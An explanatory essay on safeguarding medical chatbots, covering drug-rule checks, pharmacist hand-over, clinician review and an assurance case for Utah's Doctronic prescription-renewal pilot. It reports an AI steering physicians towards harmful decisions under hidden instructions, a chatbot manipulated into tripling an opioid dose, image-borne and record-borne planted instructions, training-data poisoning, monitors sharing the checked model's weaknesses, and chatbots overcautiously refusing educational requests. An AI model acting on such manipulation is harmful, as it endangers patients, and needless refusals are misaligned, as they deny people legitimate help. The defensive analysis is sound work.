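Many pharmacies already have something like this. *Retrieval Augmented Large Language Model System for Comprehensive Drug Contraindications* (2025) describes drug utilisation review, which gives real-time alerts when a medicine is unsafe for a child's age, in pregnancy, or in combination with another drug. Pharmacies can add maximum doses to these checks. Such rules also cover a known weakness of language models. In tests by Li and colleagues, drug interactions were the top problem area for GPT-5.3, GPT-5.5 and DeepSeek V4 Pro, though GPT-5.3 gave unsafe answers to only 0.2% of all the questions.

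A fixed rule can be wrong for some patients. Regular or high doses of aspirin are usually inadvisable in pregnancy, but doctors may recommend a low dose for women at risk of pre-eclampsia, a dangerous rise in blood pressure. *CareGuardAI* (Nasarian, Neog and colleagues, 2026) uses this case to show why a safeguard needs information about the patient's circumstances. A rule that blocked all aspirin in pregnancy could deny these women a protective drug. *MDIA* (2026), which describes a medical system with a short table of dangerous combinations, cites a 2025 NHS evaluation of a language model for medication safety. The model detected every clinical issue but fully resolved only 46.9% of cases, mostly because it applied guidelines inflexibly.

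*MDIA* also reports that its system refuses too many educational requests that merely mention a drug. The pharmacy can avoid this by applying the rule to renewals but not to general questions. However, the rule then won't catch a reply that tells the customer to keep taking the tablets she has. Pharmacists also have to keep the table up to date, and the check fails if the customer's record doesn't show that she is pregnant.

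### Handing over to a person

The blocked renewal goes to a pharmacist, who can phone the customer to ask whether she is pregnant and can also call the prescriber. The pharmacist is a strong safeguard because these calls can provide information that hasn't passed through the chatbot.

The pharmacist can't help unless the case reaches her, and a patient can often talk a chatbot out of a referral. Mediafax's *AI îi face pe plac pacientului* describes a British study that tested five free chatbots in 700 simulated conversations about sleep apnoea, a disorder that interrupts breathing at night. When the patient cooperated, the chatbots kept their advice to see a doctor in all 350 conversations. When the patient played down the symptoms and refused tests, they kept it in 225 of 350 (64%). That figure fell to 32% in the scenario where the patient had already fallen asleep at the wheel.

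Chatbots can also misjudge urgency when nobody objects. Dubois reports in *I Invented a Headache to Test AI. Here's What I Found* that when a study gave ChatGPT Health complete written cases, it chose the right level of care in only 48% of the urgent ones. The hand-over should therefore be automatic wherever possible, for example after a blocked renewal or any mention of an overdose, and the customer shouldn't be able to cancel it.

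Hand-over takes up staff time. If the pharmacy gets 10,000 messages a day and flags 2% of them, a pharmacist who spends three minutes on each of the 200 flagged messages has ten hours of work. *CG-Probes* (2026), which describes a way of flagging patients' queries, warns of this burden and of the opposite risk, missing an urgent query.

### What the layers achieve together

Suppose that, over many attacks on drug renewals, the input filter misses 50%, the model goes along with 40%, the output filter misses 40%, the drug table 5% and the pharmacist 10%. If the layers fail independently, the share of attacks that get through all five is

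0.5 × 0.4 × 0.4 × 0.05 × 0.1 = 0.0004

or one in 2,500. This looks reassuring given how weak most of the layers are.

Now suppose that the drug table fails only when the record doesn't show the pregnancy. The output filter and the pharmacist rely on the same record, so in those cases they fail too. Each layer still has the same failure rate as before, but the last three now fail together in 5% of cases instead of 0.2%, and the combined rate becomes

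0.5 × 0.4 × 0.05 = 0.01

In 10,000 attacks, that means 100 harmful renewals instead of 4. The success rate is even higher if the attacker knows about the gap. A customer who wants the drug can choose not to tell the pharmacy that she is pregnant. The last three layers then always fail, and one attack in five succeeds.

Lee, Banerjee and Lee tested adding a check on each tool call before the software carried it out, and found that a model can have the same weakness when checking calls as when proposing them. DeepSeek V4 Pro proposed the calls. When it also checked them, it wrongly allowed 12 of 1,356 unnecessary calls, all from a single style of attack. Claude Opus 4.8 and a fixed rule based on the type of task allowed no unnecessary calls. DeepSeek also wrongly blocked 1.3% of necessary calls, compared with 0.6% for Claude and none for the rule. These are best-case results, because each check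 used the same criterion the researchers had used to label the tasks. Still, they support checking a model's calls with a different model or, better, a fixed rule.

The pharmacy can get a realistic combined figure by testing each layer only on the attacks that got past the earlier ones:

P(all fail) = P(first fails) × P(second fails, given that the first failed) × …

It should also give the layers different sources of information. For example, the renewal form could include a pregnancy question for every customer of childbearing age, and the pharmacist could require a recent pregnancy test result for isotretinoin.

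### Is a clinician in charge enough?

Many clinical products rely on the assumption that a doctor will notice bad advice. Toro-Tobon and colleagues (2026) write in *Clinician in the loop* that the FDA, the EU and the World Health Organization all recommend that clinicians review AI outputs before anyone acts on them. They argue that patients can't rely on this review as a failsafe.

The strongest evidence for their view is *Subversion of clinical judgment by conversational artificial intelligence*, an October 2026 preprint by Barrit, Salvagno and colleagues. The study recruited 225 physicians from 42 countries with expertise in neurocritical care, which is intensive care for the brain and nervous system. The physicians made a series of diagnosis and treatment decisions on anonymised cases, advised by an AI model. Each physician used the same model under two sets of hidden instructions, one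 to steer them towards correct options and the other towards harmful ones. Experts had agreed beforehand which options were correct and which were harmful.

Across 2,485 decision points, harmful decisions rose from 2% with the helpful instructions to 49% with the hostile ones, an adjusted difference of 47 percentage points (95% confidence interval 43 to 51). Correct decisions fell from 83% to 25%. With the hostile instructions, 190 physicians made at least one harmful decision, compared with 21 with the helpful ones. More experienced physicians were not clearly better protected. Of those 190 physicians, 141 reported nothing unusual about the assistant, and only two physicians suspected that it was steering them.

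This study was a simulation, and no journal has reviewed it yet. Hudes, in *Who pays physicians to catch AI medical errors?*, notes that the physicians worked from written cases. On a real ward they could examine the patient or order another scan, and a nurse might object. The model also had hostile instructions throughout, with a target for each decision. That resembles an attack by a dishonest operator, or by someone who has altered the operator's instructions, more than a single planted letter. The study also compared bad advice with good advice rather than with no AI. If the good advice prevented some mistakes, a physician working alone would do worse than 2%, and the harm relative to having no AI would be less than 47 points.

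Yesil (2026), in *Adversarial AI easily manipulates expert physician decisions*, accepts that the trial doesn't show that everyday tools are malicious, but concludes that hospitals need strict model-level limits on output. Such limits would do little against a dishonest operator, who controls the model, so some of them should be in separate software that somebody else controls.

Doctors, even experienced ones, also follow wrong advice from systems that aren't trying to persuade them. The review *Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists rated mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 80% to 20% among inexperienced readers and from 82% to 46% among the most experienced.

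Training may not solve the problem either. NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong* describes a trial with 44 physicians who had all completed a 20-hour course on AI. Bihorac (2026), in *When you work with intelligent machines*, reports that those whose chatbot sometimes gave flawed advice scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those who got accurate advice. Since everyone took the course, the trial can't show whether the course helped.

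Some evidence, however, suggests that physicians don't simply copy a chatbot's assessments. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* reports a randomised trial with real patients in which a chatbot helped prepare consultations. The notes of physicians who had the chatbot were not detectably different from those of physicians who didn't. But nobody had instructed this chatbot to mislead physicians. If its advice mostly matched what they would have decided anyway, their notes would look the same whether or not they deferred to it.

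One remedy is for the doctor to form an opinion before seeing the AI's, which makes the two opinions more independent but doesn't guarantee accuracy. Bihorac describes a trial in which the AI's answer included all three of the physician's diagnoses in 48% of cases when the AI had seen them first, while the lists overlapped completely in only 3% when the AI answered first. A hospital that counts agreement between doctor and model as confirmation could therefore be badly misled. In another experiment Bihorac cites, 48 physicians listened to heart sounds with an increasingly unreliable AI, and recording their own judgement first did not make them more accurate overall.

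Human review also depends on reviewers' working conditions. Duke Health's *Meaningful oversight of medical AI beyond human in the loop* summarises a commentary that lists four requirements for effective review: knowledge of the system, time to assess its output, authority to challenge it, and the practical ability to intervene. Doctors with that authority may still hesitate to use it. *Doctors who disagree with AI could face legal jeopardy* (Bettelheim, 2026) reports research finding that doctors who overrule an AI could be more likely to lose a malpractice suit. *Who's really in the loop?* (Pakenham-Walsh, 2026) summarises a *Lancet* article that calls constant human review unrealistic in many poorer countries, where clinicians have very large patient loads.

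A clinician is therefore worth including as one layer of defense, especially if the clinician can examine the patient or check an independent source. The evidence doesn't support relying on the clinician alone, least of all when everything she knows about the case came through the model.

### Chatbots whose answers nobody reviews

Customer chatbots usually answer without any review, so the customer is the last safeguard, and probably a weaker one than a doctor. Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which experienced primary care physicians withstood AI mistakes much better than less experienced users did. The researcher Xu explains that experts can check an explanation against what they already know, while other people may be partly convinced by the explanation itself. Barrit's 49% can't be applied directly to patients, who face different decisions,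 but it gives no reason to expect them to notice a manipulated answer.

For the pharmacy, this means checking before a patient takes a dose, since nobody can undo it afterward. The drug table should cover every renewal, and a pharmacist should decide the cases it blocks. Advice is harder to control because there is no transaction to stop. For a short list of dangerous drugs, ordinary software could replace the model's answer with pharmacist-approved text, or add a fixed pregnancy warning after the output filter runs. Many customers would then see a warning that doesn't apply to them, and some would stop reading such warnings.

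The airline has more room to correct mistakes. It could hold each refund for a day and cap the daily total that the bot can promise without staff approval. With a £5,000 cap, the attacker who tried to collect £100,000 in refunds would get at most £5,000 on the first day, and the hold would give staff a chance to stop even that. He could still use up the cap on purpose and leave honest customers waiting. That delay would also be a harm, but a much smaller one than losing the money.

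## Writing and judging the assurance case: Utah's automated prescription renewals

Whoever approves a prescribing chatbot has to judge a combination of tests, filters, fixed rules and human checks, none of which is enough by itself. An assurance case presents that combination as an argument so that others can look for weak points. The imaginary pharmacy closely resembles Doctronic, a real company whose AI renews prescriptions in Utah under a state waiver. Utah has published the contract, the objections to it and some early results, which is enough material to draft a case.

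### How an assurance case is built

An assurance case breaks its top claim into sub-claims until each is narrow enough for specific evidence to support it. It also states its assumptions, the best arguments against each claim, and its context, such as the product's version and users.

Goal Structuring Notation (GSN), which researchers at the University of York developed in the 1990s, represents the case as a tree. Rectangles contain claims, called goals. Parallelograms explain how the author divided a goal into smaller ones, circles contain evidence, and a small diamond marks a goal that still has no support. The current standard also lets a reviewer attach a challenge to a claim. The diagram shows gaps that readers could miss in a long document, but it adds no evidence.

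For the pharmacy, one goal might be that no pregnant customer gets isotretinoin through the chatbot. The evidence is a set of tests in which the drug table blocked every such renewal, and the assumption is that the customer's record shows her pregnancy. A reviewer could object that some customers will hide their pregnancy. The pharmacy would then have to add a safeguard or narrow the goal, because rerunning the same tests wouldn't answer the objection.

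AMLAS, a method from the same university, applies this approach to machine learning. It has six stages: defining the component's role in the larger system, setting its safety requirements, managing the data, training the model, verifying it, and deploying it. Each stage produces evidence and part of the argument. The method suits a model that its maker trains for one defined task. A company that builds on somebody else's language model usually can't document the original training data, so it would have to leave part of the data stage unsupported.

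A safety case can also become paperwork that nobody questions. In 2006 a British Nimrod military aircraft caught fire and crashed in Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. An official review found that its safety case was full of errors and that the people who wrote it had assumed the aircraft was safe because it had flown for decades. A medical chatbot's developer could likewise assume the chatbot is safe after a few months without a reported injury.

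### How Doctronic renews a prescription

Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy can relax state rules for an AI product for a limited, supervised period. The office's *Frequently Asked Questions* explains that the agency regulating the field must agree. Here that agency was the Division of Professional Licensing. The office's contract, *Draft Agreement Between the Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy, Doctronic, LLC* (2026), has signatures from October 2025 despite the word "Draft" in its title. The service began in December, and the state announced it on 6 January 2026.

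Under the agreement, a renewal works like this:

1. The patient creates an account and proves her identity through an outside verification company.
2. She uploads a photograph of her pill bottle or an old label. The AI reads the drug and dose and checks that the name matches.
3. The system queries Surescripts, a national network of prescription records. If a newer prescription has a different dose or schedule, a physician takes over.
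4. The AI asks about side effects, other medicines, allergies, recent illness and laboratory tests, and whether the drug still works.
5. It either recommends a renewal for 30, 60 or 90 days or passes the case to a physician.
6. The pharmacy receives a prescription that identifies itself as AI-generated. The pharmacist can send it back to a Doctronic physician.

The AI is not allowed to start a drug, change a dose or renew a controlled substance. Each renewal costs $4, according to *AI begins renewing prescriptions in Utah* in Becker's Hospital Review.

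Physicians are due to become less involved over three phases. In phase one, for the first 250 patients, a physician approves each renewal before it goes to the pharmacy. In phase two, for the next 1,000 patients, physicians review every decision afterwards. In phase three, they review 5% to 10% of renewals each month. The pilot was still in phase one in October, according to Origo's *Már gyógyszert is felírhat a mesterséges intelligencia, de hol az orvos?* (2026).

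News reports describe the phases differently, which affects how much evidence the phases would produce. Becker's Hospital Review reports that physicians check the first 250 prescriptions in each class of drug. The drug list attached to the agreement has at least nine classes, so that would mean at least 2,250 reviews. If the limit is 250 patients in all, that is little more than one patient for each of about 190 drugs. For phase two, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic's AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a 10% sample instead of a review of every decision. If 1,000 patients had one renewal each and reviewers found no errors, a full review would put the upper bound on the error rate at about 0.3%, while a 10% sample would put it at about 3%.

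### A draft of the case

Doctronic and the state may have their own safety arguments. A reasonable top claim for phase three would be:

> Doctronic's AI can renew the drugs on its approved list for Utah residents without a physician's prior approval and at no greater risk than ordinary renewals, even when someone tries to manipulate it.

In the table, "supported" means public evidence fits the claim and doesn't come only from the company. "Partly supported" means relevant evidence exists but has an important gap. "Unsupported" means no published evidence gives good grounds for the claim, though it may still be true.

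| Claim | Rating | Evidence still missing |
|---|---|---|
| For now, a physician approves every renewal | Supported | None, but the claim stops being true when phase two begins |
| Only the right person can renew, and only an existing prescription | Partly supported | Tests with borrowed identities and altered labels |
| Software blocks drugs outside the list, whatever the model writes | Partly supported | Published tests of the block itself |
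| The listed drugs are safe to renew without the patient's full record | Partly supported | Outcomes for each drug |
| The AI decides as well as a careful physician | Partly supported | Sample sizes, and results from physicians outside the company |
| Nobody can manipulate the AI into an unsafe renewal | Unsupported | Adversarial tests of the renewal service |
| Later checks catch unsafe renewals before they cause harm | Unsupported | Error rates for pharmacists and for reviewing physicians |
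| Updates don't make the service less safe | Unsupported | A rule on when to repeat the tests |
| The state learns quickly of injuries and attacks | Partly supported | Deadlines, and follow-up with patients |
| Patients are better off with the service than without it | Partly supported | A comparison with ordinary renewals |

The top claim fails on this evidence because it depends on every claim below the first row, and three of those have no support. A narrower claim, that the AI is safe enough to prepare renewals for a physician to approve, is much more likely to hold.

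### How well the AI decides

Doctronic's best-known figure comes from its own study of 500 urgent-care telehealth visits, which the proposal in the agreement cites. The AI's treatment plan matched the clinician's in 99.2% of cases, or all but four. That puts the 95% upper bound on the disagreement rate at about 1.8%, which would still be a good result if the cases resembled renewals.

The urgent-care results don't carry over to prescription renewals. An urgent-care visit starts with a new complaint, while a renewal depends on whether a long-term drug still suits the patient. That may depend on a blood test or a diagnosis made since the last prescription. The study also didn't include anyone trying to deceive the system.

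Even for urgent care, the 99.2% may overstate how well the system performed. The top diagnoses matched in only 81% of visits, so in at least 91 visits the treatment plans agreed although the diagnoses did not. This can be harmless, since several minor infections are treated with the same rest and fluids, but it suggests that matching a plan was a fairly easy test. The company's founders co-wrote the study. KSL, a Utah broadcaster that carried an Associated Press story about the pilot in July, reports that nobody independent had reviewed the paper and that Doctronic plans to publish peer-reviewed studies later this year.

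The results from the pilot itself are more relevant. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases during the first five months, and the reviewing physicians agreed with 91% of those recommendations. When the AI declined and passed a case to a physician, the physician thought this appropriate 69% of the time and overly cautious the other 31%. If physicians judged all of the declined cases, overall agreement was

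0.72 × 0.91 + 0.28 × 0.69 ≈ 0.85

and Cohen's kappa, which corrects for chance, is about 0.61. This is decent agreement but clearly less impressive than 91%. The two kinds of disagreement aren't equally serious, though, because an unnecessary referral costs time while a wrong renewal can injure someone. TechTarget quotes the state's data sheet, which calls overcaution "appropriate and welcome" in a new system.

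A still higher figure, 97%, is the share of recommended renewals that at least one of two physicians approved. The second physician reviewed a case when the first wanted more information, but apparently not otherwise, so the second review could only raise the figure. The physicians also relied on the information that the AI had gathered. If it failed to ask about a symptom, or the patient lied, they would probably have approved the renewal too. Fierce Healthcare notes that the sample was small and that the data came from Doctronic's own physicians.

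The agreement names these measures without setting pass marks. A newer Utah pilot shows that the state can set them. Nolla Health's AI prescribes acne creams and must match physicians' decisions at least 95% of the time before moving to the next phase, according to Holland & Knight's *Utah Expands AI Sandbox Initiatives With New Healthcare Pilots* (2026). It must also never miss a "hard stop", a patient who doesn't qualify for the drug. Doctronic would fail the 95% test on its 91% agreement figure and pass on its 97% figure, so the state has to decide how to count agreement before it sees the results. The rule on hard stops also needs a minimum number of cases. If only 20 unqualified patients apply and the AI stops them all, its true miss rate could still be as high as 14%.

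### Missing records and risky drugs

Surescripts shows which drugs a patient has collected, but not her blood pressure, kidney function or hospital notes. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Policy Memorandum* (2026) lists conditions that a full health record might reveal and a patient might not mention, such as new kidney disease, bipolar disorder or pregnancy. Doctronic's renewal list includes lisinopril, a common blood pressure drug that can injure a foetus. A woman who doesn't mention her pregnancy could have the drug renewed, and a physician who reads only the AI's notes wouldn't know she was pregnant.

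The Office considered requiring a full record or a free telehealth visit before any renewal, but recommended only that Doctronic urge patients to choose one of these and note the reason if they refuse. It argued that a full record matters less for the listed drugs because the list already excludes those that need routine laboratory monitoring.

The same memorandum undermines this argument. It proposes that Doctronic have current laboratory values on file before renewing apixaban, rivaroxaban or clopidogrel, which reduce clotting, and a blood test on file within 30 days of the first refill of chlorthalidone, a diuretic. If those drugs need the tests, the list included some drugs that require testing. The Office also proposed removing flecainide, which treats irregular heartbeats but can itself cause dangerous ones. KSL reports that the state has since removed several drugs, including one for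 irregular heartbeats. That is an improvement, but it came after the service had opened to patients.

### Whether someone can manipulate it

In March 2026 the security firm Mindgard reported that it had manipulated Doctronic's public chatbot. According to Axios' *Researchers trick a bot that prescribes meds* (2026), the chatbot tripled a dose of the opioid OxyContin, recommended methamphetamine as a treatment and repeated false claims about vaccines. Mindgard had told Doctronic about the flaws in January, and an automated reply marked the issue as resolved. Mindgard wrote again to say that the flaws remained, but the ticket was closed a second time.

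Doctronic's co-founder Matt Pavelle replied that the company continually tests its systems against attack. He said all of its programs exclude controlled substances "regardless of what appears in a conversation or generated note", and that the Utah service has strict rules on which drugs qualify. If ordinary software enforces those rules, persuading the chatbot to endorse OxyContin wouldn't lead to a prescription for it. Mindgard didn't test the Utah service, so its findings don't show that a patient there has received or could receive an unsafe renewal.

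They do show that the exclusion has to work whatever the model outputs. On its page about the pilot, *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy acknowledged a third-party report of vulnerabilities and concluded that the safeguards substantially limit the likelihood of harm to "typical users". That may well be right, but the conclusion doesn't cover attackers, who aren't typical users.

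Most attacks on the renewal service would probably aim at drugs on the list attached to the agreement. One is a headache medicine containing butalbital, a barbiturate that can cause dependence, so a patient who depends on it has a reason to find out which answers get a renewal. He can deny his symptoms instead of using a jailbreak. People lie to doctors too, and a doctor working through a queue of refill requests might not notice. An attacker might also use the uploaded photograph, since models can follow text hidden in an image.

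The Utah service requires patients to prove their identity, which gives it an advantage over the public chatbot, which is anonymous by default. The company can count each patient's attempts and notice if an answer changes from "yes, I've had bleeding" to "no" an hour later. Neither the agreement nor the state's public update describes such a check.

An independent team could test all this with dummy identities and prescriptions, without dispensing real drugs. It would request drugs not on the list, outdated doses and renewals that are dangerous for the invented patient, and pair each with an honest request as a control. The team should report how often the AI recommended an unsafe renewal and how often the physician approved it. The agreement doesn't require such a test. Its cybersecurity section covers data leaks, server capacity, asset management and software integrity.

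### Who supervises the pilot

The Utah Medical Licensing Board (2026) asked for the program's immediate suspension in a letter from 11 of its members. The letter is dated 20 April, although ABC News' *Is AI ready to take over your prescriptions?* (2026), another copy of the Associated Press story, gives the date as March. The board objected that it had learned of the pilot only after the launch. It argued that every refill needs a fresh clinical judgement, because a patient's health, other drugs and required dose can change.

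State officials refused the next day. They wrote in the Utah Department of Commerce's *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (2026) that a physician was reviewing every renewal, that the board's role is advisory, and that several medical professionals had vetted the plan before launch. Doctronic said in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic* that it was following the process as designed, with physicians overseeing every prescription in the first phase.

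The state's answer was reasonable for phase one, when a physician can stop a bad renewal. It doesn't justify the later phases, because a physician who reviews a renewal a week later may find that the patient has been taking the drug for six days. In phase three, a prescription could carry the name of a doctor who had never looked at the case. The Division has agreed not to discipline a physician merely for being the named prescriber on the AI's renewals, provided that the physician has no direct contact with patients or other providers.

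According to ABC News, a five-member board of AI specialists oversees the program, and none of them is a doctor. The state consulted clinicians on the drug list, but consulting them before launch doesn't give them authority over the program afterwards. The agreement called for sharing the performance results with the state medical board, which makes the late notice harder to understand. Fierce Healthcare reports that the Office has since set up a joint working group with the medical board.

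Federal oversight of the service is unsettled. Doctronic regards its AI as part of the practice of medicine, which states regulate, and its executives wouldn't tell the Associated Press whether they had sought FDA's permission. FDA told Politico in January that the matter was outside its purview, according to Becker's Hospital Review. In July a spokesperson told the Associated Press only that the agency had not authorised any AI chatbots. Yet FDA's guidance treats software that makes recommendations to patients as a device, and deciding whether to renew a prescription seems to go further than recommending. Utah can't settle the question, because its waiver covers only state enforcement, as Holland & Knight stress. Until FDA takes a position, nobody outside the state government is checking the service against the rules on device security.

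### Keeping the case true after an update

Test results apply to the version tested. Replacing the language model, rewriting its instructions, adding a drug or connecting a new source of data can change how the system responds to an attack. If another company supplies the model, the operator may not be the one who decides to change it.

Doctronic co-founder Adam Oskowitz told Fierce Healthcare that the company can "tune the system" to approve more renewals in response to the overly cautious referrals. Patients would benefit if those referrals were unnecessary. But on the pilot's figures they make up nearly 9% of all requests, and the 91% agreement rate doesn't apply to them, because the AI declined to renew those cases. Tuning could also make the system less likely to stop a dishonest patient. The company should repeat both the physician review and the attacks before it uses the tuned version.

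The agreement promises regular updates and "feedback loops" that bring clinical outcomes into the AI's training, but it doesn't require a return to full physician review after an update. False reports from patients could also poison the training data if they reached it through this feedback. Reason's *Utah's AI Prescription Experiment Faces Resistance From the Medical Establishment* quotes Doctronic's assurance that it never trains on patients' data. That would remove most of the poisoning risk, but it's hard to reconcile with the agreement's promise to use clinical outcomes in training.

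Improving the system can also give attackers a new way in. Connecting health records would let the AI see that a patient is pregnant or has a poor kidney test result, but it would also bring in letters and notes by outsiders, any of which could contain planted instructions or false facts. The assurance case would then need a new sub-claim about those documents, supported by tests.

FDA has a tool for this problem, the *predetermined change control plan*, in which a device maker describes the changes it expects to make, how it will test each one, and what risks each could bring. If FDA accepts the plan as part of an application, the company can make those changes without applying again. For a language model, a good plan would include new adversarial tests with a pass mark fixed in advance, and a way to restore the old version quickly. It would exclude changes that nobody can specify beforehand,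 such as a switch to an unknown future model. A company that never applies to FDA has no such plan, but a state could write the same terms into its waiver.

### Watching for attacks and reporting harm

In phase three, physicians would review 5% to 10% of renewals, which is a poor way to find rare attacks. If an attacker obtains k unsafe renewals and reviewers sample 10%, the chance that they pick at least one is

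1 − 0.9^k

or 10% for one renewal and 41% for five. It takes 22 to reach 90%, and at 5% sampling it takes 45. Even then, a reviewer may not recognise a lie in a tidy transcript. Monitoring should therefore concentrate on suspicious cases: repeated attempts, changed answers, several patients who use the same unusual wording, or a sudden rise in renewals of one drug.

Doctronic plans to have a language model check every conversation. This covers far more conversations than checking a sample would, but the checker may share the weaknesses of the model it checks, so the company would need to find out how many known attacks the checker misses.

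The agreement requires monthly reports with the numbers of renewals and refusals, physicians' agreement rates, and complaints. Doctronic must also report any harm from a renewal "of which Participant becomes aware". The agreement sets no deadline for urgent reports and doesn't explicitly require Doctronic to report a successful manipulation that injured nobody, although the Office can ask for more information. Medical device makers must report deaths and serious injuries to FDA, usually within 30 days, but that duty applies to Doctronic only if its product is a device.

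About three months after launch, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy stated that neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. This is only mildly reassuring, because a patient who bleeds while taking a renewed blood thinner will go to a hospital, where the staff may not know that an AI renewed the prescription. To rely on the absence of reports, the state would have to contact patients after their renewals or check hospital records for them.

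Patients also need a way to hold the company responsible. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy found that Doctronic's terms of service disclaimed liability for malpractice and capped damages at $200 or six months of fees, whichever was greater. The office proposed deleting the disclaimer and lifting the cap for renewals. According to Becker's Hospital Review, the company has malpractice insurance that holds the AI to a physician's standard. That insurance would help an injured patient much less if the terms prevented her from making a claim.

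### Who may audit

The Office has begun an independent review of Doctronic's data. This should help, because Utah was mostly accepting the company's word, as Eric Bressman of the University of Pennsylvania told the Associated Press. But physicians who re-read the company's records will see only what the AI wrote down, and they won't find attacks that nobody has tried.

The United States has no general licence for auditing medical chatbots. An audit team needs security testers, physicians and a pharmacist. It also needs access to the chatbot's live version, hidden instructions and logs, and the right to publish its conclusions. If the company chooses and pays the auditor, it can avoid strict auditors. It would be better for the state to choose the auditor and bill the company.

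The Office is not a fully independent judge. Its legal mandate includes fostering innovation as well as protecting the public, and it negotiated and approved the pilot that Doctronic had proposed. State officials say they have no financial interest in the outcome, and nothing suggests otherwise, but they would naturally like the first program of its kind to succeed.

Utah seems to have learned from the criticism. In October it approved a second renewal pilot, run by the company August AI. KPCW's *Utah's new agreements could bring AI to more healthcare processes* (2026) reports that this pilot has third-party evaluators, better links to health records and a formula for deciding which drugs are too risky. The state should apply the same terms to Doctronic, whose 12-month agreement ends in late October unless the Office extends it. An extension would be a good time to add adversarial tests and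 pass marks.

### What patients could gain

Supporters have a strong argument that the present system also harms people. The Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy cites estimates that failure to take medicines as prescribed is associated with about 125,000 deaths a year in the United States, and that 22% of Utah adults have no primary care provider. A new patient may wait weeks or months for an appointment. Doctronic charges $39 for a video visit with a doctor, so a $4 renewal available at midnight could keep some people on their blood pressure tablets.

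Ordinary renewals are less careful than critics sometimes imply. Doctors often approve refills in batches without looking closely at recent tests, and Utah already lets pharmacists supply an emergency refill of up to 30 days, or the quantity last dispensed, without the prescriber's authorisation. The Office therefore argues that demanding a full record from Doctronic would hold AI to a higher standard than other ways of renewing a prescription. It also admits that the comparison has a weakness, because a pharmacist may know the patient and talks to her in person, and a full record matters most in long-term illness.

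The size of the benefit is uncertain. Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare that about 30% of the problem comes from friction in getting a prescription, a figure that includes people who can't afford the drug. If his estimate is right, friction would account for roughly 375 deaths a year in Utah, which has about 1% of the US population. The service could prevent only some of these, but preventing even a tenth would save nearly 40 lives a year, which is too many to ignore. So far the Office has only anecdotal reports of benefit, such as help in several languages and at any hour.

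Physician review limits how low the service's price can go. If a physician costs $150 an hour and spends three minutes on a renewal, the review alone costs $7.50, nearly twice the fee. Requiring full review indefinitely for every drug could end the service or raise its price for the patients it is meant to help.

Utah could set different requirements for different drugs on its list of 190, which runs from vitamin D and hay fever tablets to blood thinners. It could drop prior review for the mildest drugs after a modest test, since even a successful attack involving them would do little damage. For drugs that can cause bleeding, harm a foetus or lead to dependence, it could keep requiring a physician's approval until independent testers have tried and failed to manipulate the service.
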